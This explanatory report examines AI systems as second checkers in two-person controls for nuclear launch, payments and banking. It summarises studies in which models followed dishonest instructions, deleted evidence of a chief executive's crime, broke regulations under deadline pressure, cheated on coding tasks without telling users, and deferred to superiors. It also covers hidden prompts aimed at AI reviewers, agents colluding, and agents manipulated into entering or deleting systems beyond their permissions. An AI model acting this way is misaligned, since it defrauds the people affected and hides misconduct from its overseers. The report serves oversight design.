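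In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a study of more recent models, *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which have a limited battlefield role, in 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or gave in to its opponent's demands, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a deadline but much more aggressive in games with one.

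The effect of deadlines is relevant because a real warning would also impose a deadline. But 21 games are a small sample, and Payne chose the scenarios and the list of possible actions. A model may use a nuclear weapon in a game because it treats the exercise as a game, as human players sometimes do. The study also had no matched group of people facing the same choices.

These experiments all tested what a model would do as a leader, not whether, as the second officer, it would approve a leader's order or detect a false warning. The results are a reason not to give a language model authority to launch, but they can't be used to estimate the miss rate of a human–AI pair.

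### The argument about time

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued for much more automation in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019). They said faster and stealthier missiles could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and respond. They proposed considering an AI-based system that would carry out responses chosen in advance. An enemy would then have less reason to attack, knowing that destroying the American leadership couldn't prevent retaliation.

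The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter for a similar purpose. It was designed to pass launch authority to a small crew in a protected bunker if an attack cut off the national leadership. Supporters said this reduced the pressure on leaders to launch on a doubtful warning, because they could wait and still be sure of retaliation.

In *Out of the Loop* (2025), Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz identified another possible advantage, which is that automated nuclear threats could be more credible than threats that leave the final decision to a person. Their evidence came from survey experiments with British members of parliament and the public. An opponent cannot hope that an automatic system will back down, as a president might. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledged that the same loss of control would increase the danger of nuclear war.

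American military leaders have defended a more limited use of AI. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up decision-making but that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. Supporters of this approach argue that faster analysis would leave the president more time to think in the few minutes available.

Kimball thinks faster analysis could reduce human oversight of both the decision and the plans behind it. He also expects leaders under stress to trust the computer over their own judgement. He wants nuclear states to keep AI warning systems physically disconnected from launch authority and not to use AI to select nuclear targets. He considers a human in the loop necessary but not enough.

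At the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable, one participant argued that delay can prevent escalation because it gives diplomats and leaders time to talk. A system that saved three minutes might give the president that time to question a warning, but it might also lead the military to expect an answer three minutes sooner.

American experience with delegating launch authority supports some caution. During the Cold War, presidents authorised certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in emergencies, partly because an attack might cut off or kill the president. The last such formal authority seems to have ended in 1992. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that officials gradually recognised that the risks outweighed the benefits. An automatic response would revive this arrangement with software in place of the commander, so no person would be there to notice if the situation differed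 from the one the president had imagined.

How quickly a president needs to decide also depends on the weapons. The US has missiles in fixed silos that an attack could destroy, which creates pressure to launch them before the incoming missiles land. Submarines are much harder to find, so a country that relied on them for retaliation could wait for confirmation and perhaps require a second person's consent. But Shanahan warns that AI may help an enemy locate submarines and mobile launchers. If leaders stopped believing these weapons were safe, they would again feel pressure to launch early, even if AI had not found them.

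## Experiments on refusal: whether an AI checker stops a dishonest request

Two-person control stops abuse only if the second party refuses to go along with it. Suppose a finance manager asks the payment checker to approve €80,000 for a supplier that doesn't exist. The checker may already know that the invoice is forged, so accuracy alone won't stop the payment. She may refuse because her conscience troubles her or because she could lose her job or go to prison for approving it. Refusing may also be easier if she reports to someone other than the manager and that person would protect her.

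An AI checker only partly has the conscience, fear of punishment and separate chain of command that can lead a human checker to refuse a dishonest request. Training can make a language model decline some requests, which partly substitutes for a conscience. Punishment can't deter it in the ordinary sense, because it has no job or freedom to lose. A company can give it a separate chain of command only by choosing who writes its instructions, and that person could be the dishonest manager.

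### How often people refuse

People often fail to refuse too. In the early 1960s, the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a man in another room increasingly strong electric shocks whenever he answered a question wrongly. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. If a volunteer hesitated, an experimenter in a lab coat told him to continue. In the first version of the experiment, 65% of volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

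Obedience depended heavily on the circumstances. It fell to 47% in a shabby office away from the university, and to 40% when the volunteer and the victim were in the same room. When two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to go on, only 4 of 40 real volunteers continued to the end. In another variation, a colleague gave the shocks while the volunteer did a supporting task, and 37 of 40 continued to the end. A clerk might therefore find it easier to refuse if an AI checker had already objected, and harder if it had approved, but the colleagues in Milgram's experiments were people, and an AI may not have the same effect.

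The exact percentages are doubtful. Gina Perry, who examined Milgram's records, concluded that only half the volunteers fully believed the shocks were real, and that two-thirds of that half disobeyed. In later versions of the experiment, between 28% and 91% of participants obeyed to the end.

Studies of nurses also had varied results. In 1966, Charles Hofling had an unknown "doctor" telephone 22 nurses and order an excessive dose of an unfamiliar drug, against hospital rules. Twenty-one would have given it. But in a 1977 study that used a familiar drug and let nurses consult colleagues, only 2 of 18 were prepared to comply.

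*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) summarises several experiments on auditors, which come closer to a payment check. Auditors were more willing to sign off on a seriously misstated balance when a superior told them to, but pressure from colleagues of the same rank made no significant difference. A human checker who reports to the requester is therefore a weak baseline, and an AI checker could do better even if it approved many dishonest requests.

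### Dishonest instructions to people and to language models

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of human and AI agents in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature*. They asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent who would report ten die rolls on their behalf. The writers earned more for higher numbers, so an instruction to report a six every time was a request to cheat. Then 975 other people and the language model GPT-4 acted as the agents. The human agents earned a bonus for doing what the writer wanted, so refusing cost them money.

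In a second version, about tax, 695 people told an agent how much of their earnings to declare, knowing that 35% of the declared amount would go to the Red Cross. Another 869 people served as human agents. Across the two versions, the human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the fully dishonest instructions. Language models carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task.

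People refused far more often in the *Nature* study than in Milgram's laboratory, probably because the request came in writing from a stranger rather than from an authority in the room. A clerk whose own manager wants a payment approved is in a position closer to that of Milgram's volunteers. The gap in refusal rates between people and AI systems could therefore be smaller in a real office than in the *Nature* study.

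Köbis and colleagues also tested safeguards on four models. Without any safeguard, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of the full-cheating requests in the die-roll task, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98%. The researchers then added a general reminder about honesty, a reminder that misreporting die rolls is dishonest, or an outright ban on misreporting them. They tested each message in the model's standing instructions and at the end of the user's request. GPT-4 mostly refused under all six arrangements. The other three models refused most requests only when the ban came at the end of the user's request. A dishonest manager would be unlikely to type that ban, so the company's software would have to add it to every request.

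People can also give a model a dishonest aim without giving it a dishonest instruction. In two earlier experiments with 597 and 801 people, about 95% of those who reported their own die rolls were honest. When people delegated the reporting to a simple program, honesty fell to about 75% if they had to write explicit rules and about 15% if they only turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Similarly, a manager could tell an AI checker to clear the month's invoices with as few rejections as possible, without ever asking it to pass a forgery.

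These agents carried out a task for pennies, whereas a checker decides whether to approve someone else's work. The models date from 2023 and 2024. There seems to be no direct replication with 2026 models, so the evidence on newer models comes from different tests.

### What newer models do

*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested a much more serious request. Sixteen models monitored staff messages at a fictional company, with instructions to protect its profits and obey its chief executive. The messages suggested that the chief executive had seriously injured an employee who had discovered fraud. He then told each model to delete everything the employee had written that day.

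Each model faced the scenario ten times in January 2026. By Rivasseau's count, the models deleted evidence in 105 of the 160 runs. Grok 3, GPT-4.1 and Mistral Large did so every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never did, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had complied with nearly every request to cheat at dice, so its refusals here suggest that compliance depends heavily on how serious a request looks. That is a problem for payment checks, where a fraud may look like ordinary paperwork. But this was a single scenario, and some models may have recognised it as a test.

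*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) reports an experiment with a more routine request. Twelve models, most openly available, chose a supplier of toner cartridges. Their instructions mentioned an environmental regulation, and suppliers with the relevant certificate charged nearly twice as much as the others. Across 12 combinations of wording and penalties, the models picked a certified supplier between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time.

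When the instructions said that the law required certified suppliers and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models always complied. But when the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance dropped from 100% to 34%. It returned to 100% when an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. The model seems to have treated the small fine as the price of breaking the law, as people sometimes do. Describing a punishment can therefore affect an AI system's choices even though nobody can punish it, and it can reduce compliance.

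Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for testing it. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol never endorsed a dishonest shortcut in 200 written dilemmas, but it cheated in 103 of 120 coding tasks that it could not complete honestly. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also endorsed no shortcuts, and they never cheated in a combined 240 such tasks, so the models' written answers alone would not have shown a company which one would cheat.

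### Sycophancy when the model must give a verdict

Instead of giving an order, a dishonest manager could tell the AI checker that it is wrong to object. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested it by having eleven models judge whether the actions in 240 short stories were wrong or acceptable. A user then pushed back, and the model answered again. The study measured how often each model changed its verdict after pushback, minus how often it did so without pushback.

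| Model | Extra changes when the user stated the opposite view | Extra changes when the user mildly disputed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.1 points | 4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 points | 4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 points | 21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 points | 15.2 points |

Neither kind of pressure changed Claude Opus 5's verdicts. For the other models, the result depended so much on the wording that a single sycophancy score could mislead a buyer. Pressure also worked best on doubtful cases, which are the kind of invoice a competent forger would aim to produce. On the ten stories where Sonnet 5's repeated answers were close to evenly split, the stated opinion changed its verdict 92 points more often.

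When the models had to answer yes or no, pressure also made them more likely to answer "no". If the same happened when models checked payments, the wording of the question would matter, because a "no" to "Is this payment acceptable?" blocks the payment, while a "no" to "Is anything wrong with this payment?" lets it through.

Wang's own experiment tested whose objections would change a model's answer. Models acting as auditors estimated, for example, how much a manufacturer should set aside for unpaid bills. The company had recorded $850,000, while the audit team expected $1.9–2.0 million. Someone then told the model, without evidence, that its estimate was too high or too low. Wang ran 9,050 of these challenges across 12 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

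When the client's finance chief called the estimate too high, GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never lowered it, while Claude Haiku 5.5 lowered it in about a third of trials. But a challenge from the audit partner, the model's superior in the exercise, significantly shifted the average estimate in nine of the 12 settings. Sonnet 5.5 moved by about a quarter of the gap between the two figures, in whichever direction the partner wanted. GPT-6 and Opus 5.5 almost never moved towards the client's more flattering figure, whoever asked.

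A company could therefore find that its AI checker refuses a dishonest request from a supplier but goes along with one from the finance manager. To prevent internal fraud, the checker most needs to refuse insiders like the manager. Human auditors respond to their superiors in a similar way.

### Bribes, deadlines and submitted documents

An AI system should at least be hard to bribe, because it can't spend money and has no family for a blackmailer to threaten. In Wang's experiment, the partner hinted at a promotion and the finance chief hinted at a job. The models revised their estimates less after these hints than after an irrelevant remark of similar length from the same person, and their answers described the offer as a threat to the auditor's independence. These offers were obvious, however, and a real thief would do better to bribe the person who runs the system.

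An ordinary excuse may also work better than intimidation. Okamoto and colleagues tried nine kinds of pressure from employees, and a claim that the purchase was urgent worked best. In one condition, the instructions mentioned the regulation without ordering compliance and described weak enforcement. When an urgent deadline was added, no model chose a certified supplier more than 9% of the time, though some had rarely chosen one under those instructions even without a deadline. Even when the instructions also told the models to obey the law whatever the user said, only Qwen 3.5 Flash recovered fully, and none of the others exceeded 45%. Urgent payments are common, so a checker can't treat every deadline as a sign of fraud.

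The dishonest party may not need to talk to an AI checker, because text inside a submitted document can influence it. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 academic manuscripts containing hidden instructions aimed at AI reviewers, though this counts attempts, whether or not they succeeded. Someone could try the same method with an invoice, which also comes from the party that wants approval. A forged document can deceive a human checker too, but she is unlikely to mistake its contents for instructions from her employer.

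### Refusing honest requests

A checker that refused every payment would prevent fraud, but it would also block legitimate payments. If an AI checker wrongly refused 1% of legitimate payments, a company making 100,000 of them would have about 1,000 to sort out. Staff would soon get used to overriding the checker, and a thief could hide a forged invoice among the overrides. Delaying a payment usually does little harm, but a hospital patient may not be able to wait for a drug that the checker wrongly refused.

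None of these experiments directly measured how often models block legitimate acts. The nearest evidence is Wang's finding that when GPT-6 and Opus 5.5 revised their estimates, they almost always made them more cautious. This caution protects against a client who wants to overstate profits, but an auditor who always insists on larger reserves can also make the accounts wrong.

The models also differed in how much weight they gave supporting documents. Before any challenge, three documents backing the client's explanation moved GPT-6 Astra 70% of the way from the audit team's figure to the client's, but Haiku 5.5 only about 10%. Wang's cases had no correct answer, so neither response was necessarily a mistake. Giving documents less weight makes a checker less vulnerable to forgeries but leads it to reject more honest explanations.

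### Who configures it, who overrides it and who reads the log

The same model may refuse one dishonest request and carry out another, so the arrangements around it, starting with who writes its instructions, matter at least as much as the choice of model. In Rivasseau's test, the models were instructed to obey the chief executive, who was the criminal. A company should have someone outside the payment department write the AI checker's instructions. That person should also control software updates, because a new version may respond differently to pressure.

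A refusal also has to hold when the requester objects. If the finance manager can press "approve anyway", the AI checker can only advise. When Okamoto and colleagues added a manager's blanket permission to ignore the rules, compliance fell to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and penalty. Wang recommends letting a model revise its judgement only when it receives new evidence, and deciding in advance who may challenge it. For payments, the software could send every refusal to someone who doesn't report to the manager. That person would need the authority to release legitimate payments, because otherwise the company would soon switch the checker off.

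The log matters because models often record their own misconduct. Okamoto and colleagues examined 6,743 cases in which a model chose an uncertified supplier, and in 96% its explanation mentioned the regulation. An auditor reading those explanations could have caught most of the violations. Explanations that left out the regulation were most common in Mistral Small and Qwen 3.5 Flash, which were among the most compliant models, so a good record of compliance doesn't guarantee that a model will disclose its violations. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, models clearly explained the problem to the user in only 27% of the coding tasks where they cheated.

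Even an accurate log is useless if the only reader is the person who made the dishonest request, or if that person can have it erased, as the chief executive did in most of Rivasseau's runs. The company would need to keep the log where neither the manager nor the AI system could change it, and have someone other than the manager read it. That reader could also occasionally test the checker with a dishonest request, since a log with no refusals may mean that nobody has attempted fraud or that the checker approves everything.

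## Model tests: one AI system checking another

An AI checker that refuses every dishonest request can still miss honest mistakes, and it may be most likely to miss those that another AI system tends to make. If one language model reads the €80,000 invoice and prepares the payment, and a second model approves it, how much the second model's check adds depends on what the two have in common.

| What the two systems share | How a single fault could get past both |
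|---|---|
| Developer | The same training methods leave both with the same weaknesses |
| Training data | Both have learned the same falsehood or bad habit |
| Instructions | A mistake in the company's payment rules misleads both |
| Information | Both rely on the same forged invoice or corrupted supplier file |
| Credentials | An attacker who takes over one account can act as both |

Two systems can differ in one of these respects and still share the others. Models from rival developers, for example, may have learned from many of the same web pages. Separation can also fail. The research organisation METR reported that in July 2026, AI agents that should have had no contact communicated and acted together. A company therefore has to verify that its systems are separate.

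### Two copies with different role names

The cheapest way to have one AI system check another is to run the same model twice, with instructions that make one copy the preparer and the other the approver. The two copies' instructions differ by only a few words, and their parameters, the numbers set during training, are identical, so the approver will probably miss the same kinds of forgery as the preparer.

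*SynthAVE* (2026) measured how much variety new prompts add, using 21 AI judges that checked product data for online shops. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.53 when their models came from the same family (a developer's group of related models) and 0.34 when they came from different families. Because their errors overlapped, the 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. By the same calculation, two judges from one family are equivalent to about 1.3 independent judges, and two from different families to about 1.5. *SynthAVE* concludes that a new prompt adds little variety compared with a new model family.

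Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested copies of one model more directly. They reviewed 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6, with five planted errors in each. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of objections that were right. The model scored 27.1% when it reviewed its work in the original conversation. A copy working as a "sub-agent" in a new session with the original request scored 23.8%. A copy in a new session that received only the finished work scored 28.6%, which was not significantly better than either.

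Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reported a clear benefit from a new session, but most of that benefit disappeared after Song excluded a run whose records might not have been genuine model output. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) still gives some reason to use a new session. It cites a study of 14 openly available models in which the models missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves, but caught the same errors when they came from outside. A new session may make a model more likely to correct its work, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

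### CAPA: agreement beyond what accuracy explains

Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so a high rate of agreement doesn't show that they make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

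Chance agreement is how often two models would agree if they had the same accuracies but were otherwise independent. For questions with k options and models with accuracies a₁ and a₂, it is:

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

The first term covers questions that both models get right, and the second covers those on which both happen to choose the same wrong option. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and a CAPA of 1 means they always agree.

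Suppose two models give the same answer to 85 of 100 questions with four options each. If both are 80% accurate, chance agreement is 64% plus about 1.3%, or 65.3%, and CAPA is (85 − 65.3)/(100 − 65.3), or 0.57. If both are 90% accurate, chance agreement is 81.3% and CAPA is 0.20. So 85% agreement is a sign of strong dependence in the first case and fairly weak dependence in the second.

This example gives each model a single answer. The full CAPA measure uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so it can distinguish a confident choice from a near tie. Unlike φ, the error correlation in the joint-miss formula, CAPA also distinguishes two models that choose the same wrong answer from two that choose different wrong answers. That distinction disappears when a checker can only approve or reject. For two equally accurate models that each give a single yes-or-no answer, CAPA equals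 φ calculated across all items, good and bad.

### Judges that favour similar models

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether AI judges are lenient towards models like themselves. Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers to difficult questions, without an answer key. The judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

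Some of that correlation arises because the more accurate models also resembled the judges more. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine judges. A company that doesn't let a model check its own work could therefore still get a lenient checker if it picks a similar model.

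Shared errors, rather than favouritism, may explain this. A judge model that has learned the same falsehood as the model it is marking will accept the wrong answer even if it does not favour that model. Either cause would have the same effect on a payment, but the remedies would differ. Hiding the preparer's identity could reduce favouritism, while catching shared errors requires a checker with different knowledge.

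In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small, openly available models check their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had answered. All six were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high as for other models' errors. The estimate adjusts for some models being more lenient overall and some producing more convincing errors.

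*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern among 37 models on nine sets of problems. Models accepted more of each other's wrong answers when their solutions were more similar. Checking by a model from a different family brought the largest gains, and self-checking brought the smallest. One reason self-checking helped least may be that some newer models already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves less for a further self-check to find. Qwen3 models, for example, used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions.

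### Mistakes grow more alike as models improve

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model's mistakes were to those of models in the same group from other developers. The similarity rose with accuracy on both sets of questions, and harder questions seemed to explain little of the increase. If the trend continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a second model will catch a smaller share of the mistakes the first one misses.

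In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more models with a simpler measure. They used results from two public leaderboards to calculate how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both erred | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
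| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

They also had 20 models rate how well applicants' résumés matched job descriptions, and the models' ratings again tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction.

Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different developers, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM, after controlling for the other characteristics in the analysis. A shared base architecture, which Kim and colleagues could identify only for the Hugging Face models, added 7.6 points. More accurate models agreed more on their errors even when they had different developers and architectures. On HELM, accuracy predicted this agreement better than a shared developer did.

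Models from different vendors can also be very similar. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. A company that bought both might reasonably think it had two different checkers.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Some wrong answers are nearly right, and two good models may both choose the most plausible one without sharing an unusual weakness. The measure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often that happens. Two models could give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong, but rarely be wrong on the same question, which would make them a good pair of checkers.

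### How correlated the errors are

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured φ itself. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average φ between two models was 0.39 overall and about 0.44 for models from the same family. But the highest value, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which have different developers.

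The earlier payment example assumed a φ of 0.8 for two similar AI systems, which now looks too high for two different models. If each misses 5% of faulty payments and φ is 0.39, both miss the same 2.1%. That is about half the 4% in the earlier example, but still about eight times the 0.25% that two independent checkers would both miss. Kohli's judges were wrong on about a third of the items, so the correlation could differ for a task that models do well. The correlation was 0.44 on an easier test, where the panel was right 92.7% of the time.

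Agreement among all nine models was weaker evidence than it appeared. They were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Rewording the instructions or reversing the order of the options hardly changed the correlation, but asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46.

A human majority isn't always right, so some of these shared errors may be defensible answers. But the models' errors were still strongly correlated on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli estimates that a panel of people would be equivalent to 4 to 6 independent votes, compared with 2 to 2.5 for the models. This comparison favours people because the answer key was based on the majority human answer.

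### Whether mixing developers catches more

Song tested whether a reviewer from another developer would find more of the planted errors. In the tests below, the number of reviews was always two, and every reviewer saw only the finished work.

| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice, on 29 of the 30 pieces | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
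| Claude and GPT-5.4, on the same 29 pieces | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair was significantly better than two reviews by Claude, but not significantly better than two by GPT-5.4. Some of the gain may therefore have come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. In single reviews, Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. Both models missed the same 65 errors. Those counts imply a φ of about 0.31, almost the same as the value assumed for two people in the payment example.

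Song reports two problems with the data. The records of Claude's reviews contain no raw output, so nobody can verify them. Also, a program decided whether a reviewer had found an error, partly by matching Korean keywords. Because 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in this comparison were in English, Claude may have found more errors than the program counted.

Choosing a model from a different developer didn't make up for choosing a weaker one. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 20% of the errors on average when given the original request, while Claude found 27% in a new session without the request. A model from a different developer can also raise new false alarms. The outside reviewers sometimes flagged real products or features as nonexistent, apparently because their training hadn't covered them. An AI checker might similarly reject an invoice for software released after its training.

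Combining models through a vote has worked poorly. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), juries that took the middle verdict of three or four judges did not clearly beat the best single judge on any of seven sets of material. On one of Kohli's tests, the best model was right 84.2% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the panel. But these results apply less to two-person control, because in a vote several weaker judges can overrule the best one. If either checker can stop a payment, adding a second can't let more faulty payments through, provided the first works as before.

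Other evidence is more favourable to mixing models. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as checkers of other systems' work. Their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding. Errors with such low overlap can still be correlated. If two models each err on 10% of items and share 20.6% of the items that either gets wrong, the correlation between their errors (φ) is about 0.27. Independent models with those error rates would share about 5%.

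The models also differed in strictness. GPT-5.4 often treated optional coding requirements as compulsory, so it would be a cautious but frustrating payment checker. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of models that look for invented academic citations, found that errors were correlated among models of similar strictness. A second lenient checker may therefore add less protection than expected, even if it comes from a different developer.

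### Hiding the first answer, or asking for evidence

Hiding the first answer from a second copy of the same model keeps that answer from influencing it, but the two copies still share the same weaknesses. Jin and colleagues took questions that a model had answered wrongly and had it answer them again without seeing its first attempt. In 79% of cases, it repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it. When the models could see the answers they were checking, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones.

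A narrower check worked better. When the model's second answer differed from the first, the system identified the smallest visible difference between them, such as which side of the body was abnormal. A fresh copy of the model checked the image for that detail alone, without seeing either answer, and the system applied a fixed rule to the result to decide whether to keep the first answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had previously accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the right ones.

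For a payment, the equivalent would be to ask a model which account number the supplier file lists, without showing it the invoice, and have ordinary software compare that number with the one on the invoice. That would reveal a changed account number but not a corrupted supplier file. All the evidence in Jin's experiment likewise came from one image, so it couldn't show how much a second source would add. The models were also much smaller than the leading commercial systems, so the 71% is a poor guide to how often those systems would accept a wrong answer.

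Withholding the original request had less consistent effects in Song's experiment. It raised F1 from 24.0% to 27.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 26.8% to 29.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but made almost no difference for GPT-5.4. Song didn't test whether these changes were statistically significant. A payment checker also needs some of the information the preparer had, because without seeing the order it can't tell whether the company ordered the goods.

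Telling an AI checker how many errors to expect can make its work look better than it is. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), GPT-5.4's score for reporting the right number of errors rose from 0.58 to 0.99 when the prompt gave the number, but its score for identifying the actual errors stayed at 0.20. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for identifying errors did rise with the hint, from 0.28 to 0.51. However, a company could rarely give such a hint, because it rarely knows how many of its payments are faulty.

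### When AI review catches errors

Checking can still be useful when the same model writes and reviews the work. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 pieces of code that they had written and that a mathematical tool had proved insecure. They recognised 70 as insecure, but the other 19 would have passed the review. The models apparently had the information needed to avoid the flaws in those 70 but did not use it when writing the code.

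*VeriHarness* (2026) suggests why a second check by the same model can help. The checker can concentrate on one claim, look up a source that the first copy ignored, or compare several attempts and investigate where they differ. It can also follow a list of past failures. These advantages come from different work or different information. A company could build them into an approver, which would be far more useful than only telling the model that it is the approver.

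The benefit of checking also depends on the task. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from checking in mathematics and logic than in factual recall. Verifying a finished Sudoku is easier than solving one, but verifying an obscure fact takes much the same knowledge as stating it. An AI checker should therefore be more useful for checking the total on an invoice than for judging whether an unfamiliar supplier is genuine.

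Neither Song nor *Broken by Default* had people review the same material, so their results can't show whether AI review finds errors that people would miss. The Scottish breast-screening study provides better evidence, because its software flagged cancers that two human readers had cleared. That supports adding AI to a human pair, with people still making the final decision, but it doesn't show that a second AI system could replace those people.

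### What benchmarks cannot show about rare, costly approvals

A checker that flags everything as faulty gets a perfect but worthless score on a test that contains only planted errors. *FinVerBench* (2026), which tests models on financial statements, also included correct ones. Under its original checklist, seven of 14 runs flagged every statement as faulty, so they caught all the errors but cleared none of the correct statements.

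Benchmarks also contain far more errors than ordinary work does. Song's material had five errors in every piece, while only one in 1,000 payments is faulty in the earlier example. The higher error rate reduces the work of testing, but the results don't show how the pair would treat thousands of routine payments with an occasional forgery among them. A small test also provides little evidence about rare joint failures. If at least one of two checkers caught each of 150 planted errors, the true joint miss rate could still be as high as 2%, at 95% confidence.

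Most scores count every item equally, so a pair of models that caught 98 small errors and missed two €5 million frauds would score 98%. Those two frauds might be the hardest to catch, because a thief has more reason to prepare a large fraud carefully and can test several forgeries on the same commercial models before sending one. Test questions with agreed answers also don't represent some costly decisions well. Whether to pay a new supplier in advance may depend on a phone call that neither model can make, or on a risk that the company's directors haven't decided whether to accept.

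## Finance: control failures and supervisors' guidance

Banks have long relied on two-person rules for approvals that are rarely wrong but very costly when they are. In trading, the front office agrees trades, and a separate back office confirms each one with the other party and settles it. A trader who hides a loss or invents a profit then has to get past colleagues who have their own source of information.

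Barings, a British merchant bank, let Nick Leeson run both trading and settlement at its futures business in Singapore. He hid his losses in an error account, and they reached £827 million before the bank collapsed in February 1995. In 1994, the bank's internal auditors had recommended separating the two jobs.

### How an agent can join separate duties

Companies now enforce this separation mostly through software permissions. They can scan user accounts for anyone who holds conflicting permissions, such as adding a supplier and paying it.

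Suppose the manufacturer in the earlier payment example gives an AI agent access to the accounts mailbox so it can answer suppliers' questions. The purchasing manager later lets it update supplier details, the accounts manager lets it enter payments, and the finance department has it explain differences in the month-end reconciliation. Each permission saves somebody time, but together they allow the agent, or anyone who can manipulate it, to add a supplier, pay it and explain away the discrepancy.

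A scan would reveal the conflict if the agent had one account, but could miss it if the agent used the log-ins of the three employees it assisted or passed the work to sub-agents with separate accounts and the same instructions.

The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft published in June, suggests that firms give every agent its own identifier and only the permissions its task requires, and apply the same limit to sub-agents. The draft also suggests that firms look for agents that query more databases or customer records than they need. The board coordinates the work of national financial authorities, but its guidance isn't binding.

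An identifier helps an investigator establish which agent made a payment, but two agents with different identifiers may not be separate parties, since one administrator may control both. For a two-person rule, the company would also have to put a different person in charge of each agent's instructions and credentials.

The draft also describes a hypothetical scenario, from a British industry group's library for testing banks' resilience, in which a criminal uses AI to get around a bank's controls and create staff accounts. With two such accounts, the criminal could act as both maker and checker, and the log would show two employees. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that when a large life insurer tested its own agents, testers could manipulate them into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files.

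### One invoice, three designs

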